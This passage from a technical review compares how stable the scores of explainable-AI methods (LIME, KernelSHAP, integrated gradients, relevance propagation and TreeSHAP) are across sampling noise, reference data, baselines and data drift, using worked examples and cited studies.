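But LIME's feature selections can also be quite stable. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk score for criminal defendants and ran LIME 50 times on each of two people whom COMPAS had classified as high risk. The selected features hardly varied.

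### Comparing a change with the noise

Patel, in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026), compared LIME and KernelSHAP on the same cases and measured each against its own noise. Using UCI Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census, Patel trained a random forest to predict from twelve features whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel trained the model only once and left it unchanged.

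Patel made age less precise before it reached the model by sorting ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins and replacing each age with the midpoint of its bin. The bins had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, which gave six conditions. With three equal-width bins, for example, every age under 41 became 29. Patel then explained the predictions for the same 120 people in these six conditions and the original one, computing 3,240 KernelSHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations in total.

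Patel measured the noise floor by rerunning each method on the original data with different seeds and recording how much the score for age changed. The table shows the typical change from binning divided by this noise floor.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
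| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's response to binning was larger than its noise between runs in all six conditions. LIME's was larger in only two, both with three bins, and in one of those only narrowly. In the other four, comparing one LIME run from before the change with one from after would not have distinguished the effect of binning from ordinary variation.

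Binning may still have affected LIME in those four conditions. Each before-and-after comparison used the same seed for both explanations, so they shared the same random draws and most of the noise cancelled. The noise floor came from comparing runs with different seeds. A ratio of 0.06 therefore means that the effect was small relative to the variation between runs.

On a common scale, LIME's scores were also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP's. However, KernelSHAP evaluated 60,000 rows (1,500 subsets on 40 background rows each), while LIME evaluated 5,000. If LIME's noise falls with the square root of the number of draws, twelve times as many draws would make it about 3.5 times more consistent. That would close most of the gap, so the difference is due more to these settings than to the methods themselves.

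Binning barely changed the ranking of the features. In every condition, the median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three features was complete. Rerunning LIME on the original data changed the ranking more than binning did, with a correlation of 0.944 between two runs. Hwang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they reran SHAP on their large credit dataset, where the scores hardly changed but the top-three lists often did. Their reruns drew new background rows, which may explain the difference. The models and data also differed, and the gaps between the leading features may have been smaller.

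KernelSHAP's strong response isn't necessarily a fault. Patel proves that binning age in this way is equivalent, for KernelSHAP, to explaining the same model with a different input and different background data, so a correct explanation should usually change. The predictions changed much less, with the predicted class flipping for at most 5.8% of people. In each condition, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same class while their KernelSHAP score for age moved further than it did in 95% of the reruns. LIME may respond less because it fits a straight line across several bins, which smooths out the steps, or because its noise hides the effect. The experiment can't separate these two causes. It also covers only one dataset, one altered feature and one type of model, so the ratios will not carry over to other settings. Others can easily measure a noise floor, though, by running the same code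 with more seeds.

### Repairs that reduce the noise

The most direct way to reduce the variation is to draw more samples, which takes longer. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of an image classifier took around ten minutes. Halving the noise for the image classifier would have required about four times as many samples, and so about forty minutes.

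A stopping rule can put the extra samples where they are needed. S-LIME, which Zhou and colleagues propose, runs a test each time LIME is about to add a feature to the explanation. It checks whether the gap between the two leading candidates is large enough that a new set of samples would probably lead to the same choice. If not, it calculates how many samples the test would need and starts again. If the gap is half as large as required, for example, S-LIME needs four times as many samples. Covert and Lee's similar tool for KernelSHAP estimates the variance of the scores as it runs and uses this to determine how many samples to take.

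With S-LIME, all 20 runs on the breast cancer case chose the same first four features in the same order, and the average overlap of the top five rose from 0.59 to 0.85. The runs disagreed only on the fifth feature, where two candidates had nearly the same effect. The test can never separate two features with equal effects, so the method needs a cap on the number of samples, which was 10,000 in this experiment.

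BayLIME, from Zhao and colleagues, adds prior knowledge, such as the average explanation of similar cases or the output of another explanation method. In the simplest case, with one feature, the final score is

score = w·(prior score) + (1 − w)·(score from new samples)

where w depends on how much confidence the user places in the prior and on how many new samples there are. At w = 0.5 the sampling noise halves, which would otherwise take four times as many samples. The cost is that half of any error in the prior goes straight into the score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make the explanations "consistently and robustly bad". Without an informative prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME. With one, adding samples could at first make the runs agree *less*, because noisy new estimates began to outweigh a prior that never changes.

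Better placement of the perturbed inputs also helps. LIME uses many of its model calls on points so far from the input being explained that they get almost no weight. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) instead use optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, to calculate which points let the regression estimate the slope most precisely. They tested this on a curve with one feature, explaining 11 points 100 times each with only 10 samples per run. The average error was lower than LIME's at 10 of the points and about 35% higher at the other, which lay on the boundary of the data. Their method is still random because it adds small random shifts to the calculated points, since querying the model twice at the same point would reveal nothing new. It also assumes that the user has already chosen a suitable kernel width, and the procedure they used to find one runs LIME many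 times.

In experiments by Visani and colleagues, widening LIME's kernel made the coefficients more consistent between runs but worsened the fit to the model around the input. With their method, OptiLIME, the user sets a minimum quality of fit, and the algorithm searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. The sampling is still random, and widening the kernel also changes the quantity being estimated, since the scores then describe the model's behaviour over a larger neighbourhood.

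### Repairs that remove the random draws

Using the same random seed gives the same answer on each run, but any error from that seed remains. Other solutions replace the random draws with a fixed set of points.

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) replaces LIME's perturbed inputs with training data. It clusters the training rows, finds the row closest to the case being explained, and fits a linear regression to that row's cluster. None of these steps is random. On three medical datasets with two models each, ten runs of DLIME on one case always selected the same features. With LIME, the average share of the two runs' combined features that appeared in only one run (the Jaccard distance) ranged from 9% to 58%.

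These results show that DLIME is repeatable, but not that its scores describe the model well. Visani and colleagues note that it may approximate the model badly in regions with few training points. The hepatitis dataset, for example, had only 80 usable patients and 20 features. After a fifth of the patients were set aside for testing, the two clusters held an average of 32 patients each. LIME can create as many points as it needs near an unusual patient, but DLIME has to use whichever patients are in the cluster. Zafar and Khan accept that dataset size may affect the accuracy of the explanations. The method also needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

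The cleanest way to fix KernelSHAP is to evaluate every subset of features, which removes the sampling noise entirely. In Patel's experiment, with twelve features, this would have taken less than three times as many subsets as the study used. But each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so this approach quickly becomes impractical.

Kelodjou and colleagues propose ST-SHAP, a version that needs less computation. It fills the layers in order and draws at random only within the last one. With fifteen features and a budget of 1,200 subsets, it completes the first three layers and draws just 50 subsets from the fourth. This reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. With a budget of 1,150, it stops at the end of the third layer, so the method is deterministic, provided the background data stay the same. Completing layers takes more computation as the number of features grows. For a spam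 filter with 57 features, the first three layers contain 61,826 subsets.

Layer 1 needs only 2d subsets, and Kelodjou and colleagues suggest using it alone as an explanation method. They compared its scores with exact SHAP values on five datasets, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the scores are no better than giving every feature the same value. The average R² was above 0.9 for many of the models, but it was 0.02 for a random forest on credit card data and −0.07 for one of the dry bean models, although the rankings agreed better than the scores did.

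For example, suppose a model has four features and outputs 1 if the first three are all present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the first three features and 0 for the fourth, which the model ignores. Layer 1 first scores each feature by averaging its effect when it is added alone and its effect when it is removed from the full set, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0). These scores add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so the method subtracts 0.125 from each. The final scores are (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, −0.125), so every run gives the unused fourth feature a negative score, as if it had lowered the output. Adding the six subsets in layer 2 covers all the possible subsets and brings the fourth feature's score back to exactly 0.

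## How much do the scores depend on the reference data?

Changing the reference data can reverse an explanation even when every calculation is exact. The table gives the exact Shapley values for the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), under five choices of reference.

| Reference | Average output there | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
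| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Their mean, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 2.625 | 3.125 |

x₂ has three times the score of x₁ with the baseline (1, 0), but x₁ has twice the score of x₂ with the baseline (0, 1). The model outputs 0 at both baselines, so both pairs of scores add up to 6, and checking the total would not reveal the reversal.

The scores for the two-row background are the average of the scores for each row alone. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this holds for any background dataset whose rows fill in the absent features. Comparing the input with the mean row instead gives the same scores only for special models, such as linear ones.

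If a program draws one of the two rows at random, it returns (1.5, 4.5) half the time and (4, 2) the other half, so there is a 50% chance that the top-scoring feature differs between two runs. Averaging over a hundred independent draws cuts the standard deviation of x₁'s score from 1.25 to 0.125, but x₁ still has the higher score in about 2% of runs.

### Integrated gradients and its baseline

Integrated gradients uses no random draws in its standard form, but it needs a baseline input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to fix a problem with plain gradients. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so it gives no credit to the feature that produced the whole output.

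Their solution is to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

In the running example with baseline (1, 0), the line passes through the points (1 + α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which averages 1.5 along the line, and x₁ moves by 1, so its score is 1.5. The gradient for x₂ equals x₁, which also averages 1.5, and x₂ moves by 3, so its score is 4.5. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

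These scores match the Shapley values, but the two methods often give different results. For a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values split the credit equally between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

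In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. The points are the same each time, so the approximation error is too.

They recommend a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for object recognition or a vector of zeros for text. The scores then add up to roughly the output itself, so a reader can mostly ignore the baseline. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel in the input gets a score of exactly 0, even if it is part of a dark patch that reveals a disease on a scan. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, look for baselines with a medical meaning instead.

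Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of Shapley algorithms that a baseline of zero can be arbitrary for tabular data. Suppose a linear model adds 10 to its output for men, and the data code men as 1 and women as 0. With a baseline of zero, sex contributes 10 for a man and 0 for a woman. If we swap the codes and adjust the model so that its predictions stay the same, sex contributes 0 for a man and −10 for a woman. Using the mean as the baseline avoids this. If half the people are men, sex then contributes 5 for a man and −5 for a woman under either coding.

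### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

After choosing a background dataset, we still have to decide how to use it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they treat absent features. People often justify the Shapley value with a theorem that it is the only method with certain good properties. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this means little when there are so many Shapley values to choose from.

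The main disagreement is between two versions. The interventional version fills in the absent features from background rows, whether or not the resulting combination makes sense. The conditional version (also called observational) averages only over cases that match the input on the features that are present:

- interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest) over background rows z
- conditional: v(S) = average of f(z) over cases z with z_S = x_S

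The conditional and interventional versions can give very different scores, as an example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows. A model outputs y² and ignores its other input, x. Almost all the data consist of the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, with a very rare row (5, 5). The output at (5, 5) is 25 and the average is about 2.5, so the scores must divide a difference of about 22.5 between x and y. Under the conditional version, knowing that x is 5 is enough to identify the rare row, so whichever feature comes first gets the full 22.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25, although the model never uses x. The interventional version gives x a score of 0 and y a score of 22.5.

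The conditional version also has trouble with continuous data, where few cases match exactly. If every value in the input is unique in the dataset, any single feature identifies the row, and all the features get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. The conditional scores gave credit to the seven unused features, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Such scores would be perfectly repeatable but useless for telling which features the model used. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

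Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose. For a linear model, the interventional score is simply

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average in the reference data. The conditional score spreads credit between correlated features. They use the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the features are independent, both versions give (1, 2, 3). If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, the conditional scores become (1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2). As ρ approaches 1, x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5, since either one tells us the other.

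They tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted loan defaults, and hypothetical applicants set their highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional scores to choose the features. This is weak evidence, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change in the prediction from setting a feature to its average, so the test all but guaranteed the result.

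The second task is more informative. It used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because the fitted model tended to use only one gene from each correlated group. A researcher looking for genes to study would want the whole group.

Both versions have problems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the interventional version runs the model on unrealistic inputs, while the conditional version requires another model of how the features are related. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that experts still disagree, with one group recommending the interventional version for almost every use and another preferring the conditional version for risk management. Conditional scores can also mislead about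 causes, because two unrelated features can become associated when we condition on something they both influence (collider bias). In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) used causal knowledge to correct for this, and some associations disappeared or reversed.

The interventional version seems the better default for monitoring a model. An unused feature gets a score of 0, so a nonzero score shows that the model uses the feature. The conditional version can help find proxies. If a lender removes race from a model but other features still carry the same information, race can get a nonzero conditional score. However, the conditional version usually needs a second fitted model, which DLBacktrace is designed to avoid.

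### Choosing the reference to fit the question

Sankarapu and colleagues treat dependence on a dataset as a weakness of Shapley values. Others consider the choice of reference data part of the question an explanation answers. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* says that explanations usually account for a deviation from some baseline, so users should expect different explanations of the same prediction when the baseline changes.

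Suppose a lender's model scores applicants as income minus twice their debt, in thousands of dollars. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20. The average applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 12, while the average accepted applicant has an income of 70 and a debt of 11.

| Compared with | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −5 | −16 |
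| Accepted applicants | −30 | −18 |

Debt is the main reason this applicant scored below the average applicant, while low income is the main reason they scored below the people who got loans. Both explanations are correct, but the second is more relevant to someone asking why the lender refused them.

The baseline can also match the applicant on features the applicant can't change, such as age, as Sundararajan and Najmi suggest. Those features then get a score of 0, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change, such as education or savings. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) ties the baseline to a chosen model output, which is useful when a decision depends on whether the output passes a threshold.

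Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, starts from the question of why a model gave this prediction and not its average one. The method selects real data rows that the model itself considers average:

1. Calculate the model's average prediction, f₀, on the reference data.
2. Take a fixed number of rows, such as 100, whose predictions are closest to f₀.
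3. Shift this selection towards slightly higher or lower predictions until its average is as close as possible to f₀.
4. Use the selected rows as the background dataset.

Nothing here is random, so the same model and data always give the same background. Hentschel measured how much the scores vary when the background is chosen at random, using a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. With a new random background of 100 images for each run, the scores typically differed between runs by about 10% of their size, and two runs agreed on about 92% of the ten most important pixels. Every run used the same randomly chosen feature subsets, so all of this variation came from the background.

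A single black image was just as repeatable as Hentschel's background, but it was a much worse match for the question. The prediction for the black image was 2.13 units from the average prediction, compared with 0.16 for Hentschel's background and 0.27 for a random sample.

The full training set would also be a repeatable reference, and its average prediction is f₀ by definition. But it mixes rows with very high and very low predictions, so its scores can differ from those of a background where every row's prediction is close to f₀. "Canonical" therefore seems too strong a word for one of several reasonable references. In a companion paper, *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (2026), Hentschel applies the same idea to integrated gradients and accepts that other questions need other references. For example, a rejected credit application should be compared with accepted ones.

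If few rows have predictions near the average, the method has to include rows with predictions further from it. The method also doesn't prevent unrealistic combinations of features, because the explanation still mixes values from the input with values from the background. And it is deterministic only for a given model and dataset, so retraining the model can change which rows it selects.

### How many background rows are enough?

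SHAP's documentation has long suggested using 100 random rows as background data. In an early test of this advice, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from 44,918 hospital admissions. They explained its predictions for 13,476 of those admissions, drawing 100 random backgrounds of each size.

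Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the scores by a factor of about 14 for age and 5 for heart rate. If variance were inversely proportional to the number of rows, it would fall by a factor of ten. The overall ranking of the features also became more stable, with agreement rising from 0.43 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means that neighbouring features always kept the same order. The most and least important features were more stable than those in the middle. Yuan and colleagues studied only one dataset and one model, and did not determine an ideal number of rows.

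The overall ranking varied even though it combined scores from thousands of patients, because averaging reduces noise only if the errors are independent, and all the patients in a run shared the same background. In a linear model, if the sampled rows have an average income that is 2 too high, every applicant's income score is off by 2βᵢ, where βᵢ is the coefficient for income, and so is the average. If a monitor draws a new background for each job, its average scores can therefore jump between jobs, however many cases it covers.

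### Rerunning SHAP on the same model and person

The most detailed study of this problem is by Hwang and colleagues, who reported the case of the credit applicant with two completely different sets of reasons. They trained five types of model on each of four datasets: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (another tree-based method), a standard neural network and an FT-Transformer, which adapts the transformer architecture to tables. For each person in the test data, they ran SHAP five times, each time with a different background of 100 rows, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare.

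The table shows how often two runs produced different leading features for the same FT-Transformer and the same person. "Compressed rows" come from CTE (compress then explain), which selects rows whose overall distribution closely matches the training data.

| Dataset | People tested | Random rows | Compressed rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
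| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 32.0% |

If two features were tied for first place and chance decided between them, two runs would disagree 50% of the time. The result for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about serious late payments on loans, is not far from that. For 67.7% of the people in that dataset, the five random backgrounds did not all give the same leading feature. CTE reduced the disagreement there but not on the two smaller datasets.

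The applicant in the opening example had unusually unstable rankings. Across five runs, the credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. For the median applicant in German Credit, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

#### Why the usual distance hides the problem

A common way to compare two sets of scores is the ℓ2 distance, √Σ(φᵢ − φ′ᵢ)². By this measure, the explanations looked stable on every dataset. But if the top two features have scores of 0.050 and 0.045 in one run and swap them in the next, the distance is only 0.007, even though the main reason for the decision has changed.

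Hwang and colleagues set their threshold for a large distance by calculating how far apart two explanations would typically be if they divided a total score of 0.4 among the features at random. For the ten features in Give Me Some Credit, this gives a threshold of about 0.125, and the swap above falls far below it. Their threshold for the top-three lists was much stricter, since replacing one feature exceeded it, so part of the contrast between the two measures comes from the thresholds. But the results for the leading feature don't depend on any threshold, and they show that the instability is real.

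#### Why confident predictions can have unstable explanations

Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) and uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several types of model had less stable explanations for the confident ones.

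They suggest that confident predictions can have small scores with small gaps between them. This makes sense for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of people had serious payment problems. If the model's average prediction is close to that, a confident prediction of 3% is less than four percentage points below average. The scores for all ten features must add up to this small difference, so a little noise can reorder them.

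#### The model or the explanation?

When Hwang and colleagues varied the two seeds separately, retraining mattered more on the small datasets, and rerunning the explanation mattered more on the large ones, Give Me Some Credit and ACS Income. A likely reason is that models trained on more data are more alike, while a background of 100 rows is equally noisy for a dataset of any size.

The explanation seed did not control KernelSHAP's random choice of feature subsets. This matters most for German Credit, which has 16 features. The other three datasets have at most ten, and the study's budget covered every subset of their features. The 42.9% figure therefore probably comes almost entirely from the background rows.

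The top-three lists differed less often with more reference rows. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons in which they differed fell from 49% with 100 random rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to practically zero with all 313 training rows. But a single run on Give Me Some Credit with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one GPU, or roughly ten seconds per person. If running time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take more than two and a half minutes per person, which is too slow for many live systems.

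Switching to conditional Shapley values did not solve the problem either. On Diabetes, the top feature still differed in 5% to 6% of comparisons, compared with 7% to 9% for interventional Shapley values.

### Summarising the background with K-means

Replacing the background rows with K-means cluster centres made reruns agree closely, but it moved the scores further from those computed with the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the average ℓ2 distance from the full-data scores was 0.026 to 0.051 with cluster centres, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows. Depending on the type of model, 78% to 90% of the K-means explanations exceeded the threshold for disagreement on the top three features.

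Replacing a cluster of reference points with its centre can give the wrong average output, because a model's output for the average input can differ from the average of its outputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a feature is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and a cluster contains the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. The model's average output over the cluster is 0.25. The cluster's centre is also 0.25, but the model outputs 0 there. Rerunning the calculation with the same centre would repeat the error.

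The K-means scores are correct for a background made of cluster centres, but few people would choose to compare a borrower with that population. For a user who wants the full training data as the reference, K-means replaces visible noise with a hidden error that repeats on every run.

An important weakness of the study's comparisons with the full data is that, for some neural networks, the two sets of explanations came from separate runs in which the model's outputs didn't quite match. The background may therefore not explain the whole difference. The tree-based models didn't have this problem, so it doesn't affect the large gap between K-means and random rows for decision trees. CTE was much closer to random rows for those trees, with 16% of its explanations exceeding the threshold. The study also used few reruns, and its thresholds rest on assumptions about what a random explanation would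 look like. The study recommends running SHAP several times and reporting the range of scores and ranks instead of a single result.

### What happens when the data shift?

A live system's data keep changing, so its operator has to decide whether to update the reference data. In a linear model, feature i's score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's mean in the reference data, so an update can change the score even when the model and the input stay the same.

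The lender's model is still income minus twice the debt, but applicants' average income has risen from 45 to 55 since the model went live.

| | Old reference (45) | Updated reference (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Income score of an applicant earning 50 | +5 | −5 |
| Average income score of today's applicants | +10 | 0 |

With the old reference, the average income score rises by 10, and a monitor can detect the shift. An applicant who earns 50 gets the same score as before. But the explanation shows their income as helping them, even though they now earn less than most other applicants.

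With the updated reference, the explanation describes the applicant's current position correctly. However, the average income score is 0 by construction, so monitoring it can't reveal that incomes have risen. Someone who applied twice with the same income would also see that income go from helping to hurting their application, although the model treated them identically both times.

Frequent updates to the reference data can also hide gradual drift. If average income rises by 1 each month and the monitor always uses the previous month as its reference, the average score is +1 every month. An alert set at +5 would never go off, even after average income had risen by 30.

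The opposite error is a false alert. Suppose applicants' incomes haven't changed, but the lender switches the reference for its live explanations from all applicants to accepted ones, whose average income is 70 instead of 45. The average income score then falls by 25. If the monitor compares the new scores with old ones, it will report drift even though only the reference has changed.

Keeping an old reference brings another risk when the model is nonlinear. Interventional methods mix values from the input with values from the background. If the background dates from a period of low interest rates, they may combine those rates with today's incomes and house prices. The model may never have seen such combinations, so the scores may depend on meaningless outputs.

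For these reasons, it makes sense to keep a fixed reference for detecting drift and a current one for explaining decisions to people. Whenever the current reference changes, the operator can explain a set of old cases with its old and new versions. Since the model and inputs are the same, any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the reference.

A background like Hentschel's needs extra care because it depends on the model. Retraining can change both the model and which rows count as average, so comparing scores from before and after mixes the two effects. If the data shift so far that every new prediction is above f₀, no selection of the new rows can have an average prediction of f₀. Hentschel treats this as a sign of poor calibration or a shift in the data, and advises against forcing a baseline to fit.

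## Do methods that use only the model itself give the same scores every time?

Some explanation methods use no random draws, no background dataset and no second model. The simplest is the input gradient, which is (3, 2) in the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3). For a neural network, computing it takes one backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.

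In exact arithmetic, these methods always give the same scores for the same model and input. On real hardware, the scores can change slightly with the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. These changes are usually far smaller than sampling noise, but some situations magnify them.

### How relevance propagation divides the output

Relevance propagation divides the output among the features by passing a quantity called relevance back through the network one layer at a time. The gradient doesn't divide the output, because it describes the effect of small changes.

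Each unit in a network adds up its contributions (each input times its weight) and a constant called the bias, then passes the total through an activation function. Suppose a unit has contributions of 6 and −4 and a bias of 1, so its total is 3. In the default mode of DLBacktrace, each part gets

share = (part / total) × arriving relevance

If a relevance of 3 arrives, it is split into shares of 6, −4 and 1. The share of 1 stays with the bias, so only 2 reaches the layer below. Activation functions that flatten out are an exception: when a unit is stuck at its lower limit, the inputs that pushed it up receive no relevance, and when it is stuck at its upper limit, the inputs that pushed it down receive none.

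The formula that Sankarapu and colleagues print for negative contributions has a puzzling extra minus sign:

score of the input = −(contribution / Xₙ) × Rₙ

Here Xₙ is the sum of the negative contributions and Rₙ is their share of the relevance. Both are −4 in this example, so the input's score is −(−4/−4) × (−4) = +4. The shares become 6, 4 and 1, which add up to 11, although the relevance that arrived was only 3.

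The minus sign may be a misprint, or Xₙ may mean the size of the negative sum, without its sign, in every formula. In the second case, the total is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, and the shares are 1.64, 1.09 and 0.27, which do add up to 3. The second input counts against the output if the shares are signed, but if they are unsigned, its score shows only how strongly it acted. A user can find out which rule the library applies by running a single-unit network through it.

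DLBacktrace also has a contrastive mode, which gives every unit one score for supporting the prediction and another for opposing it. Suppose the same unit receives 3 in support and 1 in opposition. Its total is positive, so the input that contributed 6 gets the 3 in support and the input that contributed −4 gets the 1 in opposition. If the unit instead receives 1 in support and 3 in opposition, the input that contributed 6 gets the 3 in opposition, because it pushed up a unit that mainly counts against the prediction, and the input that contributed −4 gets the 1 in support. According to the company's Arya-xAI documentation, this mode ignores biases when it computes relevance, but the paper's formula includes the bias in the total.

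The paper has separate rules for attention layers, which control how much each word influences the others in a transformer model. As printed, these rules multiply the arriving relevance by values from the layer without dividing by a total. If the two values are 2 and 3, a relevance of 1 becomes 6 on each of the two paths it follows. The paper's statement that relevance is lost only through biases therefore can't be true of these rules unless the library rescales the results afterwards.

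DLBacktrace needs access to the network's weights and a rule for each type of layer, although Sankarapu and colleagues call it "model-agnostic". LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs, so an auditor who can query a model but not see its weights could use them but not DLBacktrace.

### A baseline of zero can be built in

Sankarapu and colleagues criticise integrated gradients because someone has to construct a baseline and change it as the data shift. Relevance propagation doesn't require anyone to set a baseline, but it can still compare the input with one.

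Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, study networks where F(αx) = αF(x) for every α > 0, so that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. This holds for networks that have no biases and use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If we differentiate both sides with respect to x, we get

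α · ∇F(αx) = α · ∇F(x)

so the gradient at αx is the same as the gradient at x. It therefore stays constant along the whole line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along exactly this line when the baseline is zero, so its score simplifies to

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is the input gradient multiplied by the input. A user who computes it chooses no baseline, yet gets exactly the scores of integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros. Hesse and colleagues also note that basic relevance propagation reduces to the same product in ReLU networks. (They use the result to build networks that are cheap to explain during training.)

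The running example follows a similar rule. Doubling both inputs quadruples the output, and for such functions integrated gradients gives scores equal to half the gradient times the input. Here the gradient times the input is (6, 6), so the scores are (3, 3), which match the earlier Shapley values for the baseline (0, 0).

Biases can make relevance propagation and integrated gradients give different scores. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 1) outputs 1 when x is 2. Relevance propagation assigns a score of 2 to the input and −1 to the bias. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns a score of 1 to the input, because the output stays at 0 until x passes 1.

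An input's zero point still affects its relevance score in networks with biases, just as recoding men and women changed the scores for sex. Converting a linear model's temperature input from 20 °C to 293 K makes its relevance score almost fifteen times as large, even if an engineer adjusts the bias to keep every prediction the same.

Many data pipelines subtract each feature's training average before passing it to the network. Zero then represents the average training case, so scores measured against zero still depend on a reference dataset. If a team recomputes those averages on newer data and retrains the network, the scores will be measured against a new average, even though the explanation method's settings haven't changed.

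### TreeSHAP and the counts stored in a tree

One version of TreeSHAP also needs only the model. Lundberg and colleagues describe an algorithm that walks down each decision tree. At a split on a feature that is present, it follows the input's branch. At a split on an absent feature, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training rows went each way. The tree already stores these counts. The algorithm covers all subsets of features at once, so its running time depends on the size and depth of the trees instead of doubling with each added feature.

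The other version fills in absent features from a background dataset, one row at a time, and averages the results. Lundberg and colleagues needed it to explain a model's error, as in their hospital monitoring plots. They used 200 background rows to keep the variance low, and the scores are exact only for the rows they chose.

The two versions can disagree about which feature matters most, even when they rely on the same training data. Suppose a tree gives a loan applicant 8 points for having both a job and savings, and 0 points otherwise. Of the 100 applicants in the training data, 40 have a job, and 30 of those have savings. None of the other 60 has savings. The tree splits on the job first, so it counts savings only among the 40 people with jobs. An applicant with both features gets these results:

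| | Stored counts | All 100 applicants as background |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, neither feature present | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Only the job present | 6 | 2.4 |
| Only the savings present | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Both present | 8 | 8 |
| **Score for the job** | **4.2** | **2.4** |
| **Score for the savings** | **1.4** | **3.2** |

The difference comes from the second row. When only the job is present, the stored counts give a 75% chance of savings, because 30 of the 40 people with jobs have them. The background version draws savings from all 100 applicants, which gives a 30% chance.

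Stored counts make it easy to reproduce an old explanation, because the reference is saved in the model and nobody can lose or swap it. But an operator who wants to compare applicants with a more recent population has to change the model or use the other version.

### How DLBacktrace does in its own benchmarks

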